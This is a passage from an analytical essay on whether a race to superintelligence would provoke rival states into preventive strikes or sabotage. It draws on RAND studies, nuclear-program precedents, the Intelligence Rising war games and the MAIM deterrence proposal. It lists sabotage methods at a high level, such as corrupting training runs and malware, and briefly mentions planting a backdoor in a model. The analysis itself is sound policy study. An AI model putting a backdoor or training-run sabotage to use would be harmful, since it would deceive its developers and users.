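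The racer can tighten security, but Katzke and Futerman say perfect security is impossible. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. People leak secrets by mistake, for money, under threat or out of conviction, and AI scientists may change their minds about whether anyone should build ASI. Isolating computers from outside networks and watching staff closely may also drive away the best researchers, and gathering the work in a few secure places makes it easier to attack because an enemy has fewer targets to hit.

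Katzke and Futerman cite a May 2024 RAND study on weight theft, "Securing AI Model Weights" by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It set out a five-level security scale, and a year later AI companies were still only at level 2 or 3.

The newest official evidence concerns distillation rather than stolen weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens their development time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent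 progress depends on capabilities from American models. China publicly rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the American developers who reported the practice have a commercial interest in stopping it.

Distillation does not require a break-in, so a company with perfect security around its weights would still let rivals copy some of its models' abilities if it sold access to the models. For commercial AI, that supports the first half of the dilemma. But a government ASI project might not sell access to its models. The copying that helps Chinese firms stay close today could then stop just as the American project became most threatening, which would push China toward the second half, attack or sabotage.

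Tight security would also limit what an attacker could do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage largely needs security strong enough to keep AI away from non-state thieves but weak enough for states to see and disrupt each other's projects. An American project that could stop Chinese spies would probably also stop many Chinese hackers and planted insiders. China would then have a stronger reason to attack but only riskier ways to do it.

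### A worked example of the decision

Katzke and Futerman describe the rival's choice in words and give no formula. What follows is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it does not estimate what any government would do. It uses five quantities:

- *a* is the chance that the project, left alone, would subject the rival;
- *s* is the chance that a strike stops the project;
- *e* is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war;
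- *L* is the rival's loss if the racer subjects it;
- *W* is its loss in a nuclear war.

If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is *a* × *L*. If it strikes, the strike may still fail, so its expected loss is *a* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, plus *e* × *W* for the risk of war. Striking is better when *a* × *s* × *L* is greater than *e* × *W*. Katzke and Futerman regard nuclear retaliation and an American ASI as similar threats, so *L* and *W* are equal in this example. The rival then attacks whenever *a* × *s* is greater than *e*.

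| Case | *a* | *s* | *e* | *a* × *s* | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| The strike would probably fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| The project probably poses no threat | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | No |

In the baseline case the rival attacks even though it thinks the project has only an even chance of subjecting it and the strike has a 40 percent chance of failing. With *s* and *e* at these values, an attack is worthwhile once *a* is a little more than one in six, so a rival can be far from sure about ASI and still attack.

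The result depends heavily on the other numbers. In the baseline case, a rival that thinks nuclear war is three times as bad as subjection is indifferent between attacking and holding back, and if it thinks war is any worse than that, it holds back. It also holds back if tight security means it can attack only with missiles and using them raises *e* to 0.4.

Mueller sorts the ways to avert preventive attacks into three groups, which correspond roughly to the terms in the formula. Hardening facilities and making them resilient lowers *s*. Credible threats of retaliation raise the cost of attacking. Reassurance, such as transparency or agreements to share technology, lowers *a* or makes peace more attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI sector. Katzke and Futerman's three ways out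 omit all of these measures except concealment, which Mueller counts as a form of protection, so their list is incomplete. The United States might deter an attack even by a rival that knows about the project, understands it and expects to lose the race.

Reassurance may prevent an attack even if it is not fully convincing. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose the adversary gives these probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, each conditional on the ones before. Then *a* is 0.21, and with the baseline values of *s* and *e* the adversary still attacks, though only narrowly (0.126 against 0.10). If American promises and safeguards reduce the probability of a threat to its survival to 0.3, it does not attack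 (about 0.076 against 0.10). Patell and Guest accept that reassurance is much harder if the adversary is certain that the United States will gain the advantage. An advocate of racing who assumes the adversary doubts that AI can be decisive has partly given up the premise that ASI would be decisive, or the premise that rivals know it.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a strike might only delay the project, in which case the rival would have to strike again or use the time to catch up. It also leaves out that leaders would be unsure of every number. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary on a Spanish-language site, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger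 is.

### Too sudden to stop, or too slow to be decisive

A rival can strike in time only if it has some warning. This is in tension with Katzke and Futerman's condition that ASI must bring an extremely rapid leap in military power. They discount gradual progress partly because the losing states would see the result coming and could attack or steal long before the end. By the same reasoning, rapid progress would give those states less warning. If an intelligence explosion took three weeks, China might learn of it only afterward. China would notice progress that took 15 years, but it would probably keep up with its own projects and have little reason to attack.

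Delaney recognizes this trade-off and thinks a middle case is likely. If the change took between a few months and a few years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected jump could still catch China off guard, though he thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. The middle case is plausible because a government can order a strike much faster than it can build a competing project. Six months, for example, could be enough time to strike but not to build a competitor. If the change left too little time for a strike, or enough time to build a competing project, Katzke and Futerman's argument for preemption would be much weaker.

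Katzke and Futerman could answer that a rival which understands ASI could attack before the jump, while the Americans were still building the data centers. In the worked example, it would attack as soon as *a* passed one in six. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined how such pressures might arise. The newsletter Import AI summed up the study's finding on whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Katzke and Futerman's second premise is that states do believe in powerful AI.

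To attack early, a rival's leaders would still have to risk war with a nuclear power over machines that had not yet done anything alarming. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop activity that appears harmless. They think a state might nevertheless risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, especially if its rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then the state might have little time left to act, and the racing country would have a strong reason to hide the evidence. Delaney adds that there is no definite point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Even the automation of AI research is a matter of degree, and a country could enlarge its training runs gradually so that no single step stood out as the one to stop.

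If the rival missed its chance to attack, war could still follow. The RAND study found that preventive attacks were more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although it judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. A country that had just gained a monopoly might attack its pursuers before they could catch up.

### A stolen copy that is slightly out of date

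Katzke and Futerman's espionage dilemma leaves out the case where theft only partly succeeds. Spies might steal a model that was the laboratory's best six months ago. At today's pace, a country with that model would be behind but still competitive. During an intelligence explosion, the copy might be nearly worthless if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could then be decisive. Delaney points out that even a current copy might not be enough, because China has so much less computing power. Once AI systems do the research, a country with a sixteenth of the computing power can run far fewer of them.

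China's leaders might take comfort from the copy anyway. If it led them to lower their estimate of *a* from 0.5 to 0.1, they would decide not to attack in the worked example. If the true chance was still 0.5, the United States could then win the race without a war.

The United States could not count on leaks to reassure China. It would have to let enough leak to reassure China without helping it much, and it could not reliably check the effect. A stolen model could just as easily frighten China's leaders by showing them how capable American systems had become. Spies who could reach the weights might also be able to sabotage the next training run.

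## What history, war games and analysts say about such attacks

No government has had to decide whether to attack a rival's ASI project. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programs. In those cases too, a government watched a rival build something that would shift the balance of power, and could use force most safely before the rival finished. Governments have bombed several such programs and left others alone. No state has bombed the program of a country that already had nuclear weapons, except in a war already under way.

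### Governments that struck and governments that held back

The United States probably had the best opportunity any government has had to stop a rival by force. From 1945 until 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union wanted them. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening Moscow with war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman did not do so. He had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. His government also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950 for the National Security Council, considered preventive war and rejected it, partly out of doubt that bombing would make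 the Soviet government give in.

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program. President Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the idea with Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little and that a strike would probably only delay it. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

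Five years later, the Soviet Union had the same idea. After border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had a small arsenal by then, and Moscow did not attack.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in, striking three of them.

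| Program | Who considered or made the attack | Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, on a small scale | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Israel bombed the reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Doubtful | No attack; North Korea agreed to freeze its program |
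| Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | No | Both bombed Iranian sites |

In these seven cases, the ability to hit back seems to matter a great deal, even without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and China had huge armies, and in 1994 American planners feared that North Korean artillery would kill enormous numbers of people in and around Seoul. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria did not respond in 2007. Iran is the exception, because it was attacked even though it had a large missile force, which it used against Israel and an American base in Qatar.

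### What the statistical evidence covers

Seven well-known cases are too few to settle the matter. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack a country that had fought violent conflicts with them, was highly autocratic, or had foreign policy interests that diverged from theirs. They found very little evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States accepted serious consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

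Even here, there are few cases. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, many of them during wars. In Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, the two scholars explain that their data include Allied strikes on German facilities in the Second World War, strikes in the Iran-Iraq War and the bombing of Iraq in 1991. Few of the attacks came unexpectedly, as Israel's did in 1981.

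This evidence partly supports Katzke and Futerman, because it suggests that a government that feels seriously threatened will attack even if it expects to suffer for it. The attacks on Iran in 2025, long after the data end, fit that pattern. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their work doesn't show whether the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. China would have to consider that prospect before bombing an American data center. The Soviet Union's 1969 decision not to attack China, which already had nuclear weapons, is more relevant.

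Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every attack on important sites. Iraq fired Scud missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers at Russian airfields. But Iraq and Ukraine were already at war and under bombardment, so they had much less to lose than a country at peace.

Katzke and Futerman could fairly object that none of these programs threatened anyone the way ASI would. In 1964 the United States could expect to remain far stronger than a China with a few bombs, so it stood to lose far less by doing nothing than the rival does in the worked example of deciding whether to attack. But the nuclear record cannot confirm their prediction either, because no government in the sample faced a rival about to become unbeatable.

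### Sabotage and what attacks achieve

Covert action has a longer and less cautious history. A Georgia Tech dataset covers cases in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have done this, to scientists who worked on the nuclear programs of nine nations. Israel and the United States allegedly account for more of these attacks than any other country. Britain and the Soviet Union have also carried out some. Around 2010, malware called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

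Nuclear weapons seem to offer less protection against sabotage. In 2017 American newspapers reported that the United States had for several years used cyber and electronic methods to make missile tests fail in North Korea, which had tested its first nuclear device in 2006. If the reports are right, one nuclear power sabotaged another's strategic weapons program in peacetime without starting a war. This fits the expectation that a rival of the United States would begin with hacking rather than missile strikes.

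Whether such attacks achieve much is uncertain. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from a research center at Harvard, concludes that air strikes on nuclear infrastructure do not always produce the results their supporters claim. They may halt a program for a time, but they can also push it underground, give the attacker a false sense of security and lead a state with advanced abilities to try harder. An ASI project would be harder to move underground than a small centrifuge plant because it needs so much power and cooling. But if a Chinese attack destroyed American data centers, the United States would have a strong new reason to finish the project, and far more money to rebuild than Iraq had.

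If each strike only delays the target, the rival has to strike repeatedly or use the delay to overtake it, and the risk of escalation grows with each strike.

### RAND's judgment on preventive war over AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) addresses AI directly. This working paper became the RAND study that found war unlikely in absolute terms, and more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. Burdette and Demelash assume that AI progress continues and ask how governments would respond, leaving aside whether AGI would really transform the balance of power. They identify variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and describe three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war.

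The pressure depends on what leaders expect. According to Import AI, which quotes the final version, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect those changes to come fast and the first country's advantage to last. Three expectations matter here:

- *The size of the shift.* A government that expects AGI to add a few points to economic growth has little reason to risk war over it. One that expects its missiles to become useless has a very strong reason.
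- *Its speed.* A slow shift leaves a government time to find allies or bargain, while a fast one may leave only force.
- *Its durability.* A lead that leaks away through theft and imitation hurts less than one that grows. Chinese companies' success in copying American models is a reason for Beijing to expect the first of these.

Before attacking, a government that expects a large, fast and lasting shift in power must also believe that doing so would stop the shift with consequences it could bear. It may lack any one of these beliefs, which helps explain why an attack may be unlikely even if each belief is fairly common.

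This might look like a simple contradiction of the 2024 paper, but the two claims concern different situations. Burdette and Demelash consider governments whose beliefs about AGI vary and may be skeptical, while Katzke and Futerman's second premise rules such skepticism out. An advocate of racing who cites RAND's low estimate is therefore relying on the chance that Beijing doesn't share the advocate's own view of ASI. (RAND's estimate is also about AGI, a weaker technology.)

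History offers some support for the finding about monopolies. Israel has never declared its nuclear weapons, but nearly everyone believes it has them, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran all helped to keep it the only nuclear power in the Middle East. The clearest attempts to stop a first bomb, rather than to stop a rival from catching up, were the Allied attacks during the Second World War on the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany. However, the United States did not use force to preserve its own monopoly in the 1940s, when its rival, the Soviet Union, was much larger than Iraq or Syria. It relied on secrecy, even toward Britain, and on buying up uranium ore.

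If the pattern holds for AI, the most dangerous time may come just after one side wins the race. China might expect a United States with a new AGI monopoly to attack its program, and strike first while it still could. Any argument for racing that relies on a safe period after victory has to account for the risk of such a war.

### Why analysts expect small attacks more than large ones

Karl Mueller, in his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks preventive attack is the most relevant path from an AGI race to war. He points out that for war to happen, AI has to give leaders a motive to use force that they would not otherwise have, and deterrence has to fail, so that they decide force is worth the risk. Much writing on AI concentrates on the motive. Mueller thinks deterrence deserves more attention, because animosity between states is common while wars between them have been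 rare, especially in the past 80 years. He sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

He does not find this entirely reassuring. He thinks major wars usually happen when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions, and he doubts that AI will change this. His example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Its leaders knew the odds were poor, but the alternative looked worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling something similar if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

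Mueller's list of possible targets goes well beyond data centers, including laboratories, chip plants, power stations and lines, AI models, and people, from researchers to investors. An attacker might use missiles, malware, assassination, threats or propaganda. The two features of an attack that matter most here are how outrageous it is and how easily the victim can tell who did it. Large strikes on the United States are relatively easy to deter, because no state could bomb American facilities anonymously and the attacker could expect severe retaliation. The American AI sector is also so large and dispersed that destroying it would take far more than a few small attacks.

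Small attacks may be harder to deter. Mueller notes that some would require very little of the attacker, so a government might try them even with a tiny chance of success. A state that is losing the race might also accept retaliation in kind, since the leader has more to lose if each side wrecks some of the other's computers. To deter such attacks, the United States would have to threaten something worse, and rivals may not believe it would follow through. Mueller recalls that both American and Russian leaders have failed to act on explicit threats in the past decade. A small attack can also grow into a larger war.

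This evidence supports a modified version of Katzke and Futerman's first barrier. Sabotage, theft and perhaps violence against individuals look like serious possibilities in a race, and they could escalate. A deliberate missile or nuclear strike on the American mainland looks much less likely. The 2024 paper lists cyberattacks and tactical nuclear weapons together as limited attacks, but the evidence for cyberattacks is much stronger.

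Analysts also disagree about whether a fast race or a slow one is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs with Fuhrmann, argues in the same RAND volume that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI and each side misjudges the other. She suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors who hurry cut corners on safety and security, and a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, and a government that feared sabotage would have strong reason to hide its progress.

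*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, analyzes the race with a series of game models. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in these models, meaning that neither side gains by stopping on its own, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. When Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, cooperation may become worthwhile. As with any such model, the results depend on the payoffs the modeler chooses, and they are not evidence of what Beijing's payoffs really are.

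### What happened in the war games

Katzke and Futerman support their prediction with *Intelligence Rising*, a war game in which, they write, the states that fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of it between September 2020 and July 2024 and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

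Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything its members think of, and divides its AI research effort among projects. It may do either in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams advance toward "radically transformative AI," which the designers compare to farming and the steam engine, and which is closer to AGI than to ASI.

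Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games," the bloc that was behind, usually a government and its national company acting together, attacked to stop the leader. They do not give a number. Their example is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's project or steal from it. Players also went to war with conventional forces, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman's summary is defensible, since the game's designers also write that losing blocs often use military action, but the designers do not report that most games ended in a shooting war.

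The designers say the runners-up attacked because, without a treaty guaranteeing its autonomy once the technology arrived, a state could see a rival's success as a threat to its existence. After four years of games, the facilitators were much more worried about war than when they started, and had come to think such guarantees were critical. In the games, war never improved the ending for anyone. It destroyed data centers and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

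These results are not a sound basis for estimating real-world frequencies. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They had filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and partly relied on memory for the rest. Players came mainly through the facilitators' own networks, and the five conference games were all at gatherings of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI risk. Most in-person games took place in Britain and the United States, with a few elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and none in China.

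The rules also affect how players behave. Each team has conditions for winning, and players know that the game ends around the time the technology arrives, so a player who starts a war on the last turn never faces the consequences. No team ever delayed deploying its AI because of safety worries, although the facilitators offered almost every deploying team that choice and many players knew the dangers well. This could mean that a race overwhelms people's caution, or that people in games play to win.

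However, the players were better informed than most. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, or people training for that work. Without being told to attack, many decided that attacking made sense once they were losing. The games are therefore decent evidence that the reasoning in the 2024 paper comes naturally to people in that position. They provide little evidence of how often a real government, with generals, allies and cities to lose, would act on it.

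### Taiwan's chip plants

An attack on an American ASI project could take place outside the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI, and does most of this in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and no treaty obliges the United States to defend it.

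In about a third of the most recent games of *Intelligence Rising*, China seized TSMC's plants in Taiwan by force, mainly because of the contest for computing power. This set the American side back considerably, and sometimes helped China if it could get the plants running again. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that Taiwan, though it comes up often, does not decide the result. Losing the chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made the world less stable.

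Capturing or destroying Taiwan's chip plants would slow the United States but not stop it, because the attack would cut off future chips while those already in American data centers kept working. If the United States were six months from ASI, a preemptive attack would probably come too late. An attack would be more useful early in a race, when it could hold back the American lead for years, but China's leaders would then have less reason to believe that the threat was serious enough for a war. China would also lose some of its own supply, because Chinese companies use chips that TSMC makes.

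Taiwan also makes it harder to tell attacks motivated by AI from attacks made for other reasons. Mueller observes that in a war over the island that AI had not caused, either side might still strike the other's AI sector to pressure or weaken it. Conversely, if China blockaded Taiwan over a political dispute, an American government racing to ASI might take it as the opening move against its project. Rendall and colleagues think that a race raises the chance of war in the Taiwan Strait. If they are right, an ASI race may be most likely to lead to war between great powers by worsening the already dangerous dispute over Taiwan.

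### Data centers as targets in war

Data centers became military targets in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and within days Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted Amazon's cloud services in the region.

Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf show that cheap weapons can put a large data center out of action. They also suggest that the owner's nationality offers limited protection, since Iran damaged an American company's property even though the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons. But the United States was already attacking Iran, so Iran had much less to fear from escalation than China would in peacetime. The data centers were in small Gulf states without nuclear weapons and ran ordinary commercial services, and there is no sign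 that Iran was trying to stop an AI from being trained. The strikes are therefore closer to the bombing of factories in earlier wars than to a preventive attack on an ASI project, and they do not suggest that China would bomb data centers in Virginia or Texas.

The risk of such attacks bears on where an American project puts its computers. OpenAI and its partners have been planning one of the world's largest AI campuses, Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. A rival could attack that campus to damage an American project without striking the United States, and might expect a less severe response from Washington than if it had attacked American soil.

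## Whether the threat of sabotage would restrain the race

Katzke and Futerman treat sabotage by a rival as a reason not to race to ASI. In March 2025, three months after their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on the same expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They agree that states would attack a project that was about to give a rival a monopoly on ASI. They add that a state expecting such an attack will not try for a monopoly, so the threat could prevent both the monopoly and the war while ordinary competition in AI went on. They credit Katzke with contributing to their draft.

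### How the standoff would work

The strategy's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of ASI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals fear that the state can dominate them if it keeps control of its ASI, and that the ASI endangers everyone if the state loses control.

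A rival would begin with espionage, then use insiders and hackers to sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually would give the racing state several chances to back down.

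MAIM does not prohibit advanced AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, offers "intelligence recursion" as the activity most worth deterring. The term means AI research that runs entirely without people, unlike today's research, in which AI assists them. States could still, for example, sell AI services, equip their armies with AI and build more chips. The full strategy calls for such competition, along with measures to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists.

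The threat works only if rivals can see a project's progress and disable the project. Both sides also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack, and an attack must not grow into a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are easy to watch and damage because the data centers are large, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and agreeing on inspections and on what counts as a provocation.

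MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage before ASI exists. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. A government that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to start them, whoever sabotages them. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect much less of MAIM than MAD has delivered. MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

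### What separates it from the 2024 argument

| | Katzke and Futerman | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A bid for an ASI monopoly | Invites attack, so a state should not make one | Invites sabotage, so a state should not make one and should prepare to sabotage a rival's |
| What holds states back | Each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show it | Each fears sabotage |
| Treaties | The goal, since states can monitor each other | Useful only with a way to detect and stop violations |
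| What a state may still do | Keep a general lead in AI | Compete in everything short of a bid for dominance |

The disagreement over treaties is partly about whether the threat of sabotage or the treaty comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt, and think the threat of sabotage would push them toward inspections and enforceable agreements. Katzke and Futerman start from both sides' interest in avoiding the race. But their approach also needs monitoring, and a state that caught its partner cheating would have to respond. It could resume its own project, which would restart the race, or sabotage its partner's.

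Both positions leave room for commercial AI, but commercial AI may be harder to separate from a bid for dominance than either position implies. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies already plan to automate AI research. If they are right, a company could cross MAIM's line by following its ordinary business plan, even if no government had decided to seek a monopoly.

### Seeing progress and agreeing on a line

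David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, tested the proposal against the general theory of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He derived seven conditions:

- a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line;
- its rivals can monitor the line;
- they can communicate it clearly;
- they are able to carry out their threat;
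- they are willing to;
- the threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain;
- the state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis considers the line MAIM's biggest problem. Companies automate research gradually, and the skills involved are general, so a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, and better tools and methods can improve a model considerably after training. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less. Abecassis also says that full automation is the latest point at which the line could be drawn, since an intelligence explosion might finish before rivals noticed it.

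Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between full automation and ASI. They say that if this proves wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. But Abecassis argues that this plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, yet a state without inspections may not know when to make the threat. It could threaten a rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail.

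AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misread the evidence. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with a strong model, R1, that needed much less computing power than they expected. A state that fears sabotage might also spread false information about its progress.

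Hendrycks and Khoja accept that faulty intelligence could start a conflict but say any ASI race carries this danger. They are right that a frightened government could attack without having heard of MAIM. But a government that has promised to respond at a certain line will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report that a rival has crossed it.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew that nothing would happen. These examples show that a threat can work even when the response is uncertain.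 In both, however, the defender can detect the act, either on radar or because the power fails. With AI, the defender might be unsure whether anything had happened at all.

States would have to draw the line much earlier for spies and satellites to detect a violation. Abecassis suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that rivals must be able to respond within the "breakout time", the time a state needs to move secretly beyond the permitted level. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. If AI that could automate research already existed, they might have to delete it too. Such a regime would be easier to enforce, but it would end much of the ordinary competition that MAIM is supposed to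 allow and come close to the mutual restraint that Katzke and Futerman want.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Abecassis, Delaney and Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, discuss methods that range from nearly deniable to catastrophic.

| Method | Effect on the project | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run | Loses progress or weakens the model | Developers watch runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version |
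| Malware that destroys hardware | Breaks chips or the equipment around them | Hardware varies between sites, and operators can cut the power |
| Cutting cables or grid connections | Stops work at one site | Work can move elsewhere |
| Missile strikes | Destroy data centers | There may be hundreds of targets, and the victim knows whom to punish |
| A nuclear explosion high above the country | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and the power grid, perhaps delaying AI by years | It cripples the whole country and could start a nuclear war |

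Abecassis concludes that sabotage would delay a project but probably not stop it. He estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a racing state could rebuild data centers, spread training over many places or move it into fortified sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the standoff might not last, because the number of sabotage methods may shrink as each side learns from the attacks it has suffered.

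Hendrycks and Khoja think, however, that hardening a project against all these attacks would badly slow it, and Delaney says the delay might let China catch up. He also describes a subtler kind of sabotage. China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or just claim that it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use that model for military work.

A delay matters most if it erases the leader's advantage. Sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would nearly eliminate the six-and-a-half-month lead that 80,000 Hours reported. But the United States would presumably sabotage Chinese projects in return, as the American teams do in the exercises. If both sides were delayed by six months, the lead would not change.

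### Why a partial threat may not deter

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the strategy, argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to stop in advance. According to the argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a state that halts its project loses essentially as much as one whose rivals destroy it, since either way it loses the project.

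Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the threat of sabotage would need to be to restrain a state. Suppose that an ASI monopoly is worth 100 to the racing state, and that *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let *C* be the harm to the state from racing, including wasted money, damage from attacks and the risk of a wider war. If giving up is worth 0, the state expects to gain from racing whenever (1 − *s*) × 100 is greater than *C*.

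- If *C* is 5, sabotage deters the state only if it succeeds more than 95 percent of the time.
- If *C* is 40, because the rival threatens much more than the project, a success rate above 60 percent is enough.
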